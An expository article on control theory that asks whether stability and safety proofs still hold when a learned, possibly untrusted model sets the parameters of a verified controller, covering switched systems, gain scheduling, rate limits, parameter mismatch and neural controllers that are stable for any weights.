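# Do formal guarantees hold when a learned model sets the parameters of a verified component?

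## What a guarantee says about parameters

A controller is a device or program that makes a machine do what its operators want, such as keep an aircraft level, a room warm, or a car at a set speed. Many controllers are simple enough that engineers can prove in advance how they will behave. Engineers can also do this for some related components, such as filters that block unsafe commands and estimators that work out a vehicle's position from noisy sensors. All of these have parameters, which are numbers that an engineer traditionally chose once and then left alone. Increasingly, engineers let a machine-learning model choose them while the system runs. Whether the proof still holds when the model chooses badly depends on what the proof assumes about the parameters, and those assumptions vary considerably between proofs.

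Cruise control measures the gap between the car's speed and the set speed and moves the throttle in proportion to that gap. The constant of proportionality is called the gain. In the simplest model, a gain of k leaves (1 − k) times the previous gap after each correction. A gain of 0.5 halves the gap every time, while a gain of 2.5 turns a gap of 1 km/h into −1.5, then 2.25, so the car's speed moves further from the set speed with each correction. One line of algebra proves that the gap converges to zero for every fixed k strictly between 0 and 2. That proved statement, together with its assumptions, is a certificate, and the gains between 0 and 2 are its admissible set. If a neural network picks k from the slope of the road and the weight of the luggage, the network is the parameter setter.

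The setter is untrusted if the safety argument assumes nothing about its output beyond what a separate parameter check enforces. The parameter check is trusted code that accepts, corrects or rejects a proposed value before it takes effect. An untrusted setter may be wrong, and hold a gain that suits an empty car when the car is full. It may be erratic, and jump between gains because a sensor is noisy. Somebody may also have tampered with it, in which case its values are adversarial, chosen and timed to do the most harm.

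This arrangement has a precedent in runtime assurance, where an unverified controller proposes actions and a verified gate passes, alters or blocks them. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that if the safety argument rests on the gate, engineers can retrain or replace the learned part without repeating the argument. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than verifying the controller. A gate on parameters can fail in its own way, though, because the simplest one checks each value against a list of approved values and can approve every value in a sequence that wrecks the system.

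### Stability and staying inside a set

A system's state is a list of numbers that describes it at a given moment. For the simple cruise control, the list has one entry, the speed gap, while for a drone it includes position, tilt and velocity. The controller reads the state and acts on the machine, the machine responds, and the controller reads the new state. The machine and controller together form the closed loop, and certificates for controllers are statements about it.

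The most common such statement concerns stability. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes several meanings of the word. In the weakest sense, a system is stable if it stays close to its target whenever it starts close. Asymptotic stability also requires the system to converge to the target. Here, "stable" has the stronger meaning, with the state converging to a target of zero from any starting point.

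A Lyapunov function makes it possible to prove this without working out every possible motion, which is usually infeasible. The function assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and this number falls as the system moves. For a ball rolling in a bowl with friction, the number can be the ball's energy. The energy keeps dropping, so the ball must end up at the bottom, and nobody has to calculate its path. *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems* (Liberzon, 2023) describes the method more formally, as replacing the behaviour of a many-dimensional state with that of one quantity. For the cruise control, that quantity can be the size of the speed gap.

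*Physical AI* notes that a stable robot may drive through an obstacle on its way to the goal, so safety requires a property other than stability. A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. A safety certificate typically proves that a specified set of collision-free states is forward invariant under the closed loop.

### Three forms of guarantee

Let x(t) be the state at step t, θ(t) the parameter value at that step, and Θ the set of admissible parameter values. The closed loop computes the next state as x(t+1) = f(x(t), θ(t)). A theorem that this loop is stable can take three forms.

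- Fixed-parameter guarantee: for every value θ in Θ and every starting state, if θ(t) = θ at all steps, then x(t) goes to zero.
- Any-sequence guarantee: for every sequence θ(0), θ(1), θ(2), … of values in Θ and every starting state, x(t) goes to zero.
- Restricted-sequence guarantee: for every sequence of values in Θ that also obeys a stated rule on changes, and every starting state, x(t) goes to zero. The rule might cap how fast the parameter moves, or set a minimum time between switches.

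An any-sequence guarantee implies the other two, since constant sequences and rule-abiding sequences are special cases. Neither of the other two implies an any-sequence guarantee. For example, with two settings and 20 steps there are 1,048,576 possible sequences, and a fixed-parameter guarantee covers only the two constant ones.

The form of the guarantee also determines what the parameter check must do. For an any-sequence guarantee, it is enough to check that each value is in Θ. This holds even if an adversary observes the state before choosing each value, because the theorem covers every sequence of values in Θ. For a restricted-sequence guarantee, the check must also track whatever the restriction refers to, such as earlier values or the time of the last change. If there is only a fixed-parameter guarantee, no check is enough unless it keeps the parameter from changing or someone proves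 a stronger guarantee.

Control theorists study this problem in switched systems, which jump between several laws of motion. The first example in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) is a car with a manual gearbox, which responds to the throttle differently in each gear. Liberzon concedes that stability under every possible order of switching is a very strong demand, and that asking which orders are harmless may seem more practical. He defends studying the strong version partly as groundwork for the more realistic one and partly for its mathematical elegance. There is a simpler reason to demand the strong version when an untrusted model sets the parameters, because nobody can rule out any order of switching.

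In the cruise-control model, the first two forms differ only slightly. If the gain stays between 0.1 and 1.9, every correction leaves at most 0.9 of the speed gap, so the gap closes whatever order the gains come in. If the gain can take any value between 0 and 2, the gap may not close. A setter that chooses 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16 and so on stays within the admissible set, yet the speed gap levels off at about 58 per cent of its initial size. Any one of these gains would have closed the gap if the setter had held it, but the setter keeps switching to a weaker one before that happens.

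Real cruise controls also keep a running total of past errors, which adds a second number to the state and makes much worse outcomes possible.

### Two settings that are harmless alone

Let the state have two entries, (x1, x2), and let the controller have two gain settings. Setting 1 produces the next state (c·x2, 0), and setting 2 produces (0, c·x1), where c is a fixed property of the machine.

If setting 1 is held fixed, the state (x1, x2) becomes (c·x2, 0) after one step and (0, 0) after two, because the second entry is zero after the first step. Setting 2 does the same with the entries exchanged. Either setting, held fixed, is therefore guaranteed to bring any state to exactly zero in two steps, whether c is 0.9 or 1,000.

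If c = 2 and the settings alternate, beginning with setting 1, a state that starts at (0, 1) moves through (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and (0, 16). It grows by a factor of 4 every two steps, or 1,048,576 after 20 steps. All 20 settings would pass a parameter check that compares each value with the list {1, 2}.

Setting 1 moves the second entry into the first, amplifies it by the factor c, and erases the rest. Setting 2 does the same from the first entry to the second. Repeating either setting deletes the amplified value at the next step, but alternating them moves the value back and forth and amplifies it each time. Jungers (2009), in *The Joint Spectral Radius*, a monograph on products of matrices, proves that testing each system separately is enough for a finite list of linear systems whose entries all influence one another in the same single direction. The result does not apply here because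 the two settings move values in opposite directions.

The example also distinguishes the three kinds of untrustworthy setter. A setter that is wrong but constant does no harm. An erratic setter that tosses a fair coin at each step almost certainly does none over 20 steps. From (0, 1), exactly one of the 1,048,576 sequences of that length avoids sending the state to zero, and that one multiplies it by 1,048,576. A few thousand random test runs would very probably miss it. An adversary finds the bad sequence at the first attempt, but so does a model that has learned a sensible-looking rule, such as choosing the setting that acts on whichever entry is further from target. That model chooses setting 1 at (0, 1) and setting 2 at (2, 0), which reproduces the destructive alternation without an adversary.

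With c = 0.9, the state shrinks toward zero whatever the order of the settings. The state's length is the square root of x1² + x2². Setting 1 leaves a state of length 0.9|x2| and setting 2 leaves one of length 0.9|x1|, so each step leaves at most 0.9 times the previous length. After 22 steps, the length is below a tenth of its starting value. Vladimirov (2024) works through the boundary case, c = 1, in *Joint spectral radius and forbidden products*. There, the alternating state moves between (0, 1) and (1, 0) forever, so its length stays constant.

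The joint spectral radius of the two matrices determines this border. It is the largest average factor per step by which any sequence of settings can multiply the state in the long run, and it equals c for the pair above. Jungers shows that a linear system which switches within a bounded set of matrices is stable under every sequence if and only if this radius is below 1. Testing one setting at a time cannot reveal the radius, because each setting alone gives a long-run factor of zero for every c.

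Switching can cause instability even when neither setting erases part of the state. In another pair of matrices from Jungers, each alone shrinks the state by about 6 per cent per step in the long run, but alternating them makes it grow by about 75 per cent every two steps. The restricted form of the guarantee can still hold for such pairs. In the example with two settings, the system is stable even at c = 1,000 if the setter must hold each choice for at least two steps. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) treats two inward spirals that are unstable under arbitrary switching, and certifies them as stable when switches may happen only inside two small regions of the state space.

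### The shared Lyapunov function

Each setting is stable alone, so each has a Lyapunov function. It is worth seeing where these two perfectly good proofs fail to add up. For c = 2, the quantity V1 = |x1| + 3|x2| falls at every step under setting 1, and V2 = 3|x1| + |x2| falls at every step under setting 2. The alternating run looks like this:

| Setting just used | State | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
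| none (start) | (0, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | 12 | 4 |
| 1 | (8, 0) | 8 | 24 |

V1 drops from 3 to 2 while setting 1 is active, as its proof requires. Setting 2 then lowers V2 from 6 to 4 but raises V1 from 2 to 12, which neither proof rules out.

A common Lyapunov function, one that decreases at every step under every setting, solves this problem. For c = 0.9, the length of the state is such a function. Every step shortens the state, so the order of the settings does not matter. For c = 1, no such function can exist, because it would have to be smaller at (1, 0) than at (0, 1) and also smaller at (0, 1) than at (1, 0).

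A shared Lyapunov function is therefore sufficient for a guarantee that covers any sequence of settings, provided the function falls by at least some minimum proportion under every setting. The shrinking gains of the cruise control show why this condition is needed. For linear systems with finitely many settings, a shared function is also necessary. Shorten and colleagues review the theorems showing that one exists whenever such a system is stable under arbitrary switching.

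Finding a shared function can be hard. Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved in 2000 that no algorithm can decide, for every finite set of matrices with rational entries, whether the joint spectral radius exceeds 1. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) extends the result to pairs of matrices with only positive entries. Engineers mostly search among quadratic functions, for which efficient numerical methods exist, but in 1999 Dayawansa and Martin constructed a pair of systems that is stable under all switching and has no shared quadratic function. A failed search therefore doesn't show that a system is unstable. It is less clear how much these limits matter in practice. Jungers wrote in 2009 that he knew of no practical problem that had stayed unsolved because a joint spectral radius was too hard to compute.

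Forward invariance is easier to preserve when settings change. If the same set is forward invariant under every fixed setting, each step from inside the set lands inside it, so the state stays there whatever the order of settings. If each setting has its own safe set, switching settings can take the state out of one of them. In the table, the states with V1 at most 3 form a forward invariant set for setting 1. The run starts in that set and stays there under setting 1, but leaves it under setting 2.

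### Wrong results and slow ones

Some parameters cannot do this kind of damage. Suppose a program looks for the point where a continuous curve crosses zero. It keeps two endpoints, one where the curve is below zero and one where it is above, cuts the interval somewhere between them, and keeps the piece whose ends still have opposite signs. If a learned model chooses where to cut, it cannot lose the crossing, because the program checks the signs after the cut and the check works for any cut. A model that always cuts very close to one end only makes the search much slower. But if the model chooses the interval width at which the program stops, the program can return an answer too coarse to meet its error bound.

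Some designers deliberately make the guarantee independent of how well the parameters are chosen. In *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026) re-optimise a neural controller during operation. They warn that swapping one stabilising controller for another can itself destabilise the loop, so their stability proof relies only on a limit on the controller's gain and a rule for when the controller may change. The proof does not depend on the quality of the optimisation, so stopping the optimiser early makes the controller worse without making the loop less stable.

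The certificate determines which kind a parameter is. The cruise control with ever weaker gains satisfies a certificate that the speed gap never grows but violates one that the gap goes to zero. Deadlines also affect which kind a parameter is. *Physical AI* points out that a proof in continuous time may not hold if sampling is slow or a solver runs out of time. A badly chosen cut wastes some electricity in an overnight calculation, but in a drone's controller it may mean that no command is ready when the motors need one.

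## Gain-scheduled controllers

Engineers changed controller parameters during operation long before neural networks did, mostly with a lookup table. An aircraft's elevator turns the nose much harder at high speed than at low speed, so a gain that suits a landing approach is too strong in fast flight. Gain scheduling therefore gives the controller different gains for different conditions. Shamma and Athans describe the usual procedure in *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*, outlined below.

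1. The designer picks operating points that span the range of conditions, such as combinations of speed and altitude.
2. Near each point, the designer replaces the equations of the plant (the control engineer's word for the machine under control) with a linear approximation.
3. For each approximation, the designer works out a linear controller and proves that the closed loop is stable.
4. In operation, a sensor measures the scheduling variable, which identifies the current condition, and software interpolates the gains between neighbouring points.

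In flight control, the scheduling variable is typically dynamic pressure, which rises with air density and the square of airspeed. Gain scheduling has long been used in jet engines, submarines and aircraft, and part of its appeal is that it fits existing certification procedures. Leith and Leithead note in *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design* that safety certification often relies on linear methods, and that developing new procedures for nonlinear ones may be prohibitively expensive.

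Each proof in step 3 is a fixed-parameter guarantee for one operating point. Shamma and Athans warn that the assembled controller may have none of the proved properties, not even stability. They note that engineers have instead inferred those properties from extensive simulation.

### Why the parameter has to move slowly

Let θ(t) be the operating condition, and let the closed loop's state x obey dx/dt = A(θ(t))x, where A is a matrix. Control engineers call the loop "frozen" when θ is constant. The state of a stable frozen loop eventually decays, but it may grow first. After t seconds, the state's length is at most m·e^(−λt) times its initial length, where λ is the rate of decay and m, which is at least 1, bounds the temporary growth.

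Shamma and Athans trace the instability to that growth. If θ changes at the wrong moments, the system leaves each frozen loop while the state is still growing, so the state never decays. The pair of harmless settings in the previous section fails in the same way.

Their theorem puts a number on "slowly". Let L be the fastest rate at which the matrix A changes. The loop is stable if every frozen loop satisfies the bound above with the same m and λ, and

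L < λ² / (4m ln m).

The proof divides time into intervals of about (2 ln m)/λ seconds and compares the real loop with one whose matrix is frozen during each interval. Each interval is long enough for the frozen loop to undo its temporary growth and shrink the state by a further factor of m. Drift in the real matrix reduces that margin, and the condition on L ensures that some of it is left.

With λ = 1 and m = 2, the matrix may change by up to 0.18 per second, and with m = 10 the limit drops to 0.011. With m = 1 there is no temporary growth and no limit on the rate, because the state's length is a shared Lyapunov function for every frozen loop. The theorem restricts only the rate, so θ can cross its whole range if it moves slowly enough.

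The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Frozen loops can have large temporary growth and still be safe together, because the growth accumulates only if its direction lines up from one moment to the next. Shamma and Athans (1991), in *Guaranteed Properties of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-varying Plants*, extend the argument to loops with time delays and other effects that the designer's model leaves out, which also keep their fixed-point properties if the variation is slow enough. Leith and Leithead add that in all such results, the more modelling error a loop must tolerate, the more slowly its parameter must vary.

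### A design that fails at speed

Shamma and Athans gave the standard example in *Gain Scheduling* (1992). MathWorks' *Gain-Scheduled LQG Controller*, a worked example from the company behind the MATLAB software, reproduces it with this plant:

dx1/dt = x2

dx2/dt = −(1 + p/2)x1 − 0.2x2 + u

This is a weight on a spring with little friction, and u is the force that the controller applies. The parameter p lies between −1 and 1 and varies the spring's stiffness between 0.5 and 1.5. The controller, whose gains change with p, estimates the state from a noisy position reading, feeds the estimate back, and uses an integrator to remove any lasting error.

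With p frozen, the loop responds the same way at every value of p, with no overshoot or lasting error, and settles in under a second. The response still looks like the frozen one when p = cos(0.02t), but it diverges when p = cos(2t). Bernhardsson and Åström obtain the same instability from the same plant and design weights in *Gain Scheduling*, a set of lecture slides from Lund University.

MathWorks simulates the slow run for 10 seconds, during which cos(0.02t) only falls from 1 to 0.98. A full cycle would take 314 seconds. The plot therefore shows something close to a frozen loop, which is weak evidence that slow variation is safe, so that claim has to rest on a proof.

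In the fast run, the step response would mislead an engineer following the old rule of thumb, "schedule on a slow variable". The loop settles in less than a second and p takes about three seconds to complete a cycle, so p looks slow. But the step response hides the slower decay of the spring's oscillation, which the controller cancels instead of damping. That oscillation dies out by itself at about 10 per cent per second. Bernhardsson and Åström note that with p = cos(2t) the plant is unstable even without the controller. The spring naturally swings at about 1 radian per second, and varying its stiffness at twice that frequency amplifies the oscillation, much as a child pumps a swing. Averaged over a cycle, this adds roughly 12.5 per cent per second and friction removes 10 per cent, so the oscillation grows by about 2.5 per cent per second, or about twelvefold over the 100 seconds of the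 simulation.

### Putting the speed limit into the proof

A linear parameter-varying (LPV) model is linear in the state, but its matrices depend on a parameter that may move. LPV analysis looks for a Lyapunov function that can change with the parameter, V = xᵀP(θ)x, where P(θ) is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive for every nonzero state. Differentiating V along the motion gives

dV/dt = xᵀ [ A(θ)ᵀP(θ) + P(θ)A(θ) + Σ θ̇ᵢ ∂P/∂θᵢ ] x,

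where θ̇ᵢ is the speed of the i-th parameter. The first two terms in the bracket come from the motion of the state. The sum appears because V itself changes when the parameter moves, even if the state stands still. If the bracket is negative definite, meaning that it makes dV/dt negative for every nonzero x, for all allowed parameter values and all allowed speeds, then V always falls and the loop is stable.

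When P is constant, the sum disappears, and the guarantee holds for any sequence of parameter values, however fast they change. When P varies, the guarantee holds only if the parameters change no faster than the speed limit used in the calculation.

The spring without its controller is small enough to work through by hand. Take

V = (1.038 + p/2)x1² + 0.38x1x2 + x2².

Its derivative is

dV/dt = (ṗ/2 − 0.38 − 0.19p)x1² − 0.02x2².

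The worst case is the softest spring, p = −1, where the first coefficient is negative only if ṗ is below 0.38. Capping the rise of p at 0.37 per second therefore guarantees stability over the whole range from −1 to 1. The slow signal cos(0.02t) never changes faster than 0.02 per second, so the proof covers it for all time. The fast signal cos(2t) reaches 2 per second, so the proof does not cover it. For maximum rates between 0.37 and 2 per second, this V shows neither stability nor instability. p may fall at any rate, because softening a stretched spring takes energy out of it.

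No constant P can work over that whole range, since it would imply stability under cos(2t), where the plant is unstable. If p stays between −0.39 and 0.39, however, V = x1² + 0.2x1x2 + x2² decreases no matter how p varies or how fast. For this plant, the designer can keep the full range by limiting how fast p changes, or get a guarantee for any sequence of p values by restricting p to about two fifths of the range.

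Checking that constant P takes only two calculations. Every entry of AᵀP + PA is a straight-line function of p, so if the matrix is negative definite at both ends of an interval, it is negative definite throughout. With several parameters, the same argument reduces the test to the corners of a box, as Chumalee and Whidborne explain in *Gain-scheduled H1 Control via Parameter-Dependent Lyapunov Functions*. At each corner, the condition is linear in the unknown entries of P. Engineers call this a linear matrix inequality, and standard solvers can find a suitable P, or establish that none exists, for problems far too large to solve by hand. The full loop in the spring example has six states, so its P has 21 separate entries.

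Checking the corners is not always enough when P also varies with θ, because the products P(θ)A(θ) generally contain squares of the parameters and the straight-line argument then fails. Chumalee and Whidborne restore a finite test by adding inequalities, 40 of them for a model with four corners. A 1995 result by Apkarian and Gahinet, summarised by Bernhardsson and Åström, uses matrix inequalities to produce both the controller and a proof that covers every motion of θ within a bound. Other work, including *Parameter-Dependent Control Lyapunov Functions for Stabilizing Nonlinear Parameter-Varying Systems* (2025), extends the approach to nonlinear models.

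Many designers use a grid instead. They impose the inequality at a finite number of parameter values, solve for P, test the answer on a finer grid, and start again with more points if it fails. Chumalee and Whidborne caution that the result is not necessarily reliable and depends on the choice of points. For example, satisfying the inequality at p = 0.1 and p = 0.2 doesn't prove that it holds at p = 0.15. To prove that it holds between grid points, the designer must show that it holds with some margin at each point and that the matrix cannot change by more than that margin before the next one. This requires a bound on how fast the matrix changes with θ, which the grid alone doesn't provide.

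Such gaps are more serious when an untrusted model sets the parameter. Air pressure passes through a narrow band of bad values in a moment, but a learned model can hold the parameter there. Restricting the model to values on the grid would avoid the gaps, but every change would then be a jump, and a proof that assumes a finite limit on how fast the parameter changes doesn't cover jumps.

### When the plant is nonlinear

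The spring's resting position is zero for every p. Most scheduled plants are nonlinear, and their resting state moves with the operating condition. An aircraft at a new speed needs a new angle of attack and a new elevator position, and the linear model describes only deviations from these values. *A Comparison of LPV Gain Scheduling and Control Contraction Metrics* (2019) writes out the consequence. If σ is the scheduling variable, the deviation obeys

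dx_δ/dt = A(σ)x_δ − E(σ)σ̇,

where E(σ) measures how far the resting state moves per unit of σ. The last term acts as a push in proportion to the scheduling speed. If it is strong enough, it drives the state out of the small neighbourhood in which the linear model was accurate, and the proof no longer applies.

A moving parameter therefore weakens what a designer can prove about such a plant. Hansson, Helmersson and Glad show in *Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems using Frozen Stationary Linearization* that the state ends up in a region around the moving resting point, though not necessarily at the point itself. In their two-state example, the parameter lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Their LPV condition allows it to move at up to 0.174 per second, compared with about 0.153 from the constants they report for the older frozen-parameter test. At half the 0.174 limit, their formulas imply that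 any state within 0.215 of the resting point ends up within 0.037 of it. As the speed approaches the limit, the outer radius shrinks and the inner radius grows until they meet at 0.126, where the guarantee disappears.

### A feedback path that nobody designed

So far θ has been an outside signal, like the weather. In many schedules it is the plant's own output, and that creates a problem of a different kind. MathWorks' *Hidden Couplings in Gain-Scheduled Control* demonstrates it with examples from Rugh and Shamma's survey *Research on gain scheduling* (2000). The plant is

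dx/dt = −x + u, y = tanh(x).

The curve y = tanh x flattens as y approaches 1, so near a constant output p, a small change in x changes y by only (1 − p²) times as much. The designer compensates by raising the gain on the current error to 1/(3(1 − p²)) and the gain on the accumulated error to 1/(1 − p²). Every frozen loop then has the same characteristic equation, s² + (4/3)s + 1 = 0. The coefficient 4/3 is the damping, and oscillations grow if it turns negative.

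The software can compute the second term by multiplying each error by the gain and then accumulating the results, or by accumulating the raw errors and multiplying the total by the gain. The two programs behave identically when p is constant, so no test at a fixed value of p can distinguish them.

Now let p be the measured output y, and let the plant rest at some positive output. In the program that multiplies last, the accumulated total is not zero, because it supplies the force that holds the plant in place. If y rises slightly, the schedule raises the gain, the gain multiplies the stored total, u increases and y rises further. None of the fixed-point designs contained this loop. With it included, the characteristic equation becomes

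s² + (4/3 − 2p·artanh(p))s + 1 = 0,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The damping reaches zero when p·artanh(p) = 2/3, which happens at p ≈ 0.725, the limit that MathWorks gives. In its simulation of a step to 0.7, the program that multiplies first settles, while the other falls into a sustained oscillation.

Capping the speed of p does not restore convergence, because the oscillation starts from movements slower than any cap. At best, a cap keeps the oscillation small. If p is instead scheduled on the commanded output, which doesn't react to the plant, both programs are stable and perform identically. Multiplying the error by the gain first also works, because the error is zero at rest and a slight change of gain leaves the product at zero.

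Shamma and Athans showed that controllers that agree at every fixed value of the scheduling parameter can differ once the parameter moves, so the choice of internal variables may decide whether the loop is stable. *Guaranteed Properties for Nonlinear Gain Scheduled Control Systems* (Shamma and Athans, 1988) shows that when the schedule follows the plant's output, the matrix that governs the real loop differs from the one in the designs made at fixed operating points. Flight-control researchers now include this coupling between schedule and output in the model from the start. *Quasi-LPV Transformations for Robust Gain Scheduling of Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion-based Controllers* (Pollack, Theodoulis and Wang, 2025) does so for a simulated flexible wing.

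A neural network that computes a gain from the plant's sensor readings is scheduling on the output. In the tanh example, the hidden term is proportional to the slope of the schedule. An engineer can read that slope off a table, but a network's slope may be steep in places nobody has examined. Multiplying before accumulating also protects against this. If the network's output is smooth and positive, the loop stays locally stable however steep the network is, because the slope still multiplies an error of zero.

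### The wrong gains for the plant

Classical scheduling also assumes that the controller uses the same θ as the plant. For example, a sensor measures dynamic pressure, and the table returns the gains for that pressure. A learned setter can choose gains for some other condition θ̂ while the plant is in condition θ, which gives the closed loop the matrix A(θ, θ̂). The fixed-point designs were tested only on pairs where θ̂ = θ, which make up 10 of the 100 possible pairs when there are ten operating points.

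A lorry fitted with the cruise control from the previous section might respond four times as strongly to the throttle when empty as when full. The designer therefore chooses a gain of 0.8 for the full lorry and 0.2 for the empty one, so that each correction removes 80 per cent of the speed gap. If the setter misclassifies an empty lorry as full, it applies a gain of 0.8 instead of 0.2, and a gap of 1 km/h becomes −2.2 km/h after one correction and 4.84 km/h after the next. Both gains are in the table and the gain has not changed quickly, so neither a list of approved values nor a limit on the gain's rate of change catches the mistake. The opposite mistake only makes the lorry sluggish, because each correction removes 20 per cent of the gap.

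Mismatch isn't always dangerous. In the tanh example, the gains designed for any output stabilise the plant at any other constant output. But showing this requires checking mismatched combinations of gains and output, which the fixed-point designs don't cover.

A lemma in Shamma and Athans's proof offers one way to cover mismatch. If a frozen loop has constants m and λ, and a disturbance changes its matrix by less than λ/m, the state still decays, however erratically the disturbance varies. An untrusted setter's error can be such a disturbance. The argument also works when the plant drifts, provided that mismatch and drift together stay within the same stability margin. With λ = 1 and m = 2, a plant that never moves tolerates a mismatch of less than 0.5 in the matrix, and a perfectly matched one may drift at up to 0.18 per second. If the mismatch can reach 0.25, the permitted drift falls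 to about 0.045 per second. The plant must therefore change slowly, but the setter's error can vary at any speed as long as it stays within the mismatch bound.

Designers who distrust a scheduling variable have used this idea for years. *Variable-Pitch Power Regulation of Tethered-Wing Systems Based on Robust Gain-Scheduling H-infinity Control* (2022) concerns a power-generating tethered wing whose condition depends on three quantities. One of its designs schedules only on the tether's length and treats variation in the other two quantities as uncertainty. Another schedules on all three but still allows for errors in those two. Both proofs treat the uncertainty as an extra feedback loop and require a signal to come back smaller after going round it once, which is the condition in the small-gain theorem.

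Mismatch can also be deliberate, as a way to reduce computation. In 1992, Shamma and Athans proposed a controller for parameters that vary fast. It computes the gain of its state estimator continuously from an equation that takes in the recent history of θ, instead of looking the gain up, and the estimator is stable at any speed of variation. Cha, Rotkowitz and Anderson start from this controller in *Gain Scheduling using Time-varying Kalman Filter for a class of LPV Systems*. Because the computation is heavy, they solve the problem in advance at a few operating points and tune the controller to a nearby one. They prove stability by making the regions around the points so small that the mismatch stays below a threshold. In their example, where the parameter follows sin(3t), four points between −1 and 1 are enough for a response almost identical to the original controller's.

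The lemma states that stability holds under "arbitrarily fast variation", but the discussion describes variation that is fast but not infinitely fast, and this narrower wording fits the argument better. The feedback gains still come from designs that hold θ fixed, so the feedback must act much faster than θ changes. The method also requires a minimum-phase plant, roughly one whose response a controller can invert without becoming unstable.

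Each of these proofs requires a known bound on the mismatch. In Cha and colleagues' proof, the bound is the width of a region, because the software picks the region from a measured θ. If an untrusted model picks the region, the mismatch can be as large as the entire range of θ. A parameter check can restore the bound if it has its own trustworthy measurement of θ and rejects any proposal too far from that measurement.

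Often no such measurement exists, which is why the engineers wanted a learned model. The certificate then has to cover every combination of plant condition and controller setting. For the lorry, this means keeping the gain below 0.5. If the gain stays between 0.05 and 0.45, each correction leaves at most 95 per cent of the gap, whatever the load or the order of the gains. But a full lorry then closes at most 45 per cent of the gap at each correction, instead of 80 per cent.

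### Who enforces the speed limit

In an aircraft, physics limits how fast dynamic pressure can change, because the aircraft has mass and needs time to accelerate or climb. This may be why designers have been relaxed about exactly how slow the change must be. Leith and Leithead found that designers widely invoke the slow-variation theorems to justify their controllers but rarely determine the limit for the application at hand. That may be good enough when physics keeps the variation slow, but a parameter check needs a numerical limit.

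A neural network's output has no physical inertia, so it can go from one end of its range to the other between two control steps. A rate limiter prevents such jumps in the parameter. It is a few lines of trusted code between the setter and the controller that move the parameter towards the setter's output by at most a fixed amount per step. The parameter that reaches the controller then obeys the limit whatever the setter outputs, and the restricted-sequence guarantee holds, provided that the proof also covers any mismatch. The limiter also provides the parameter's exact rate of change, which some LPV controllers need as an input. Chumalee and Whidborne note that this rate is usually unavailable or hard to estimate for a measured variable.

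The limiter passes through all the values between one admissible value and another, so those values must also be admissible for the proof to hold. They always are if the admissible set is a single interval, but with several gains, a straight line between two good combinations can cross a bad region. A digital limiter also moves in small jumps, whereas the LPV condition above assumes smooth motion. The discrete version of the condition replaces the derivative with a comparison of consecutive steps. If the next state is A(θ)x, then A(θ)ᵀP(θ⁺)A(θ) − P(θ) must be negative definite for every θ and every next value θ⁺ that the limiter allows.

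Limiting how fast a learned model changes the controller's parameters does not limit how fast the rest of the system changes. In *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky combine a schedule with parameters that are adjusted automatically in flight, and prove that the aircraft's motion stays bounded if the commands it follows vary slowly enough. If another learned model issues those commands, their rate of change must be limited too.

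A low rate limit can make the controller's gains lag behind the plant. At 0.37 per second, a parameter needs 5.4 seconds to travel from −1 to 1. If the plant makes the same change in one second, the controller spends several seconds with the wrong gains, even if the setter outputs the correct value from the start. The limit therefore has to be low enough for the stability proof and high enough for the gains to keep up with the plant. If no limit satisfies both conditions, the proof must treat the lag as mismatch, or the designer must narrow the parameter range until a constant P exists.

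## Neural controllers replaced during operation

An engineer can test the handful of numbers that a gain schedule has at each operating point, but a neural controller can have thousands of weights, too many for anyone to list the good combinations. Some control theorists have designed controllers for which every combination of weights gives a stable closed loop, so a training program can search the weights without risking instability. This guarantee covers weights that stay fixed after training, but engineers now want to retrain the network while the plant is running.

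### A controller that reacts only to disturbances

Suppose the plant follows

x(t) = f(x(t−1), u(t−1)) + w(t),

where u is the controller's command and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The starting state counts as the first disturbance, so w(0) = x(0). An ordinary feedback controller computes u from x, so errors can grow as they go round the closed loop.

*Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) uses an older technique, internal model control, to remove the loop. At each moment, the controller does the following:

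1. It uses a model of f to predict the current state from the previous state and command.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the measured state. If the model is exact, the difference is the disturbance w(t).
3. It passes the disturbances recovered so far to an operator M, usually a recurrent neural network, which computes the command.

The controller cannot influence the disturbance, so its own commands never come back to it.

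The theorem measures a signal by its total size over all time, for example by its energy, the sum of its squared values. An operator is stable if every finite-energy input produces a finite-energy output. If the plant is stable in this sense and the model is exact, the closed loop is stable for every stable M. This is because M turns a finite-energy disturbance into a finite-energy command, and the plant turns the disturbance and the command into a finite-energy state, which must decay to zero.

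Furieri and colleagues also prove the converse, that every controller that keeps such a plant stable has this form for some stable M. For linear plants and controllers, this is the Youla parametrisation from the 1970s.

This structure tolerates even a poor choice of M, as a plant with one state illustrates. Let x(t) = 0.5x(t−1) + u(t−1) + w(t), and let M multiply the disturbance by a number m. If the state starts at 1 and nothing disturbs it afterwards, m = −0.5 brings it to zero in one step. A much worse choice, m = 100, sends it to 100.5, but the state then halves at every step and is below 1 again seven steps later. An ordinary feedback controller with the same gain, u = 100x, would multiply the state by 100.5 at every step.

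The remaining step is to build a network that is stable for any weights. A simple example is a network with one memory cell s, where s(t) = tanh(a)·s(t−1) + b·w(t) and u(t) = c·s(t). Training can set a, b and c to any numbers, but tanh(a) always lies between −1 and 1, so the memory always fades. Furieri and colleagues use recurrent equilibrium networks, which are much larger but also stable for any weights. Giacomelli, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems*, point out that a network of limited size may not be able to represent every stabilising controller, but the loop is still stable for any weights.

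### The plant and its model

If the plant is unstable by itself, the designer first stabilises it with a conventional base controller, then adds the network's command to the base controller's. The setter may choose the network's weights but must not change the base controller.

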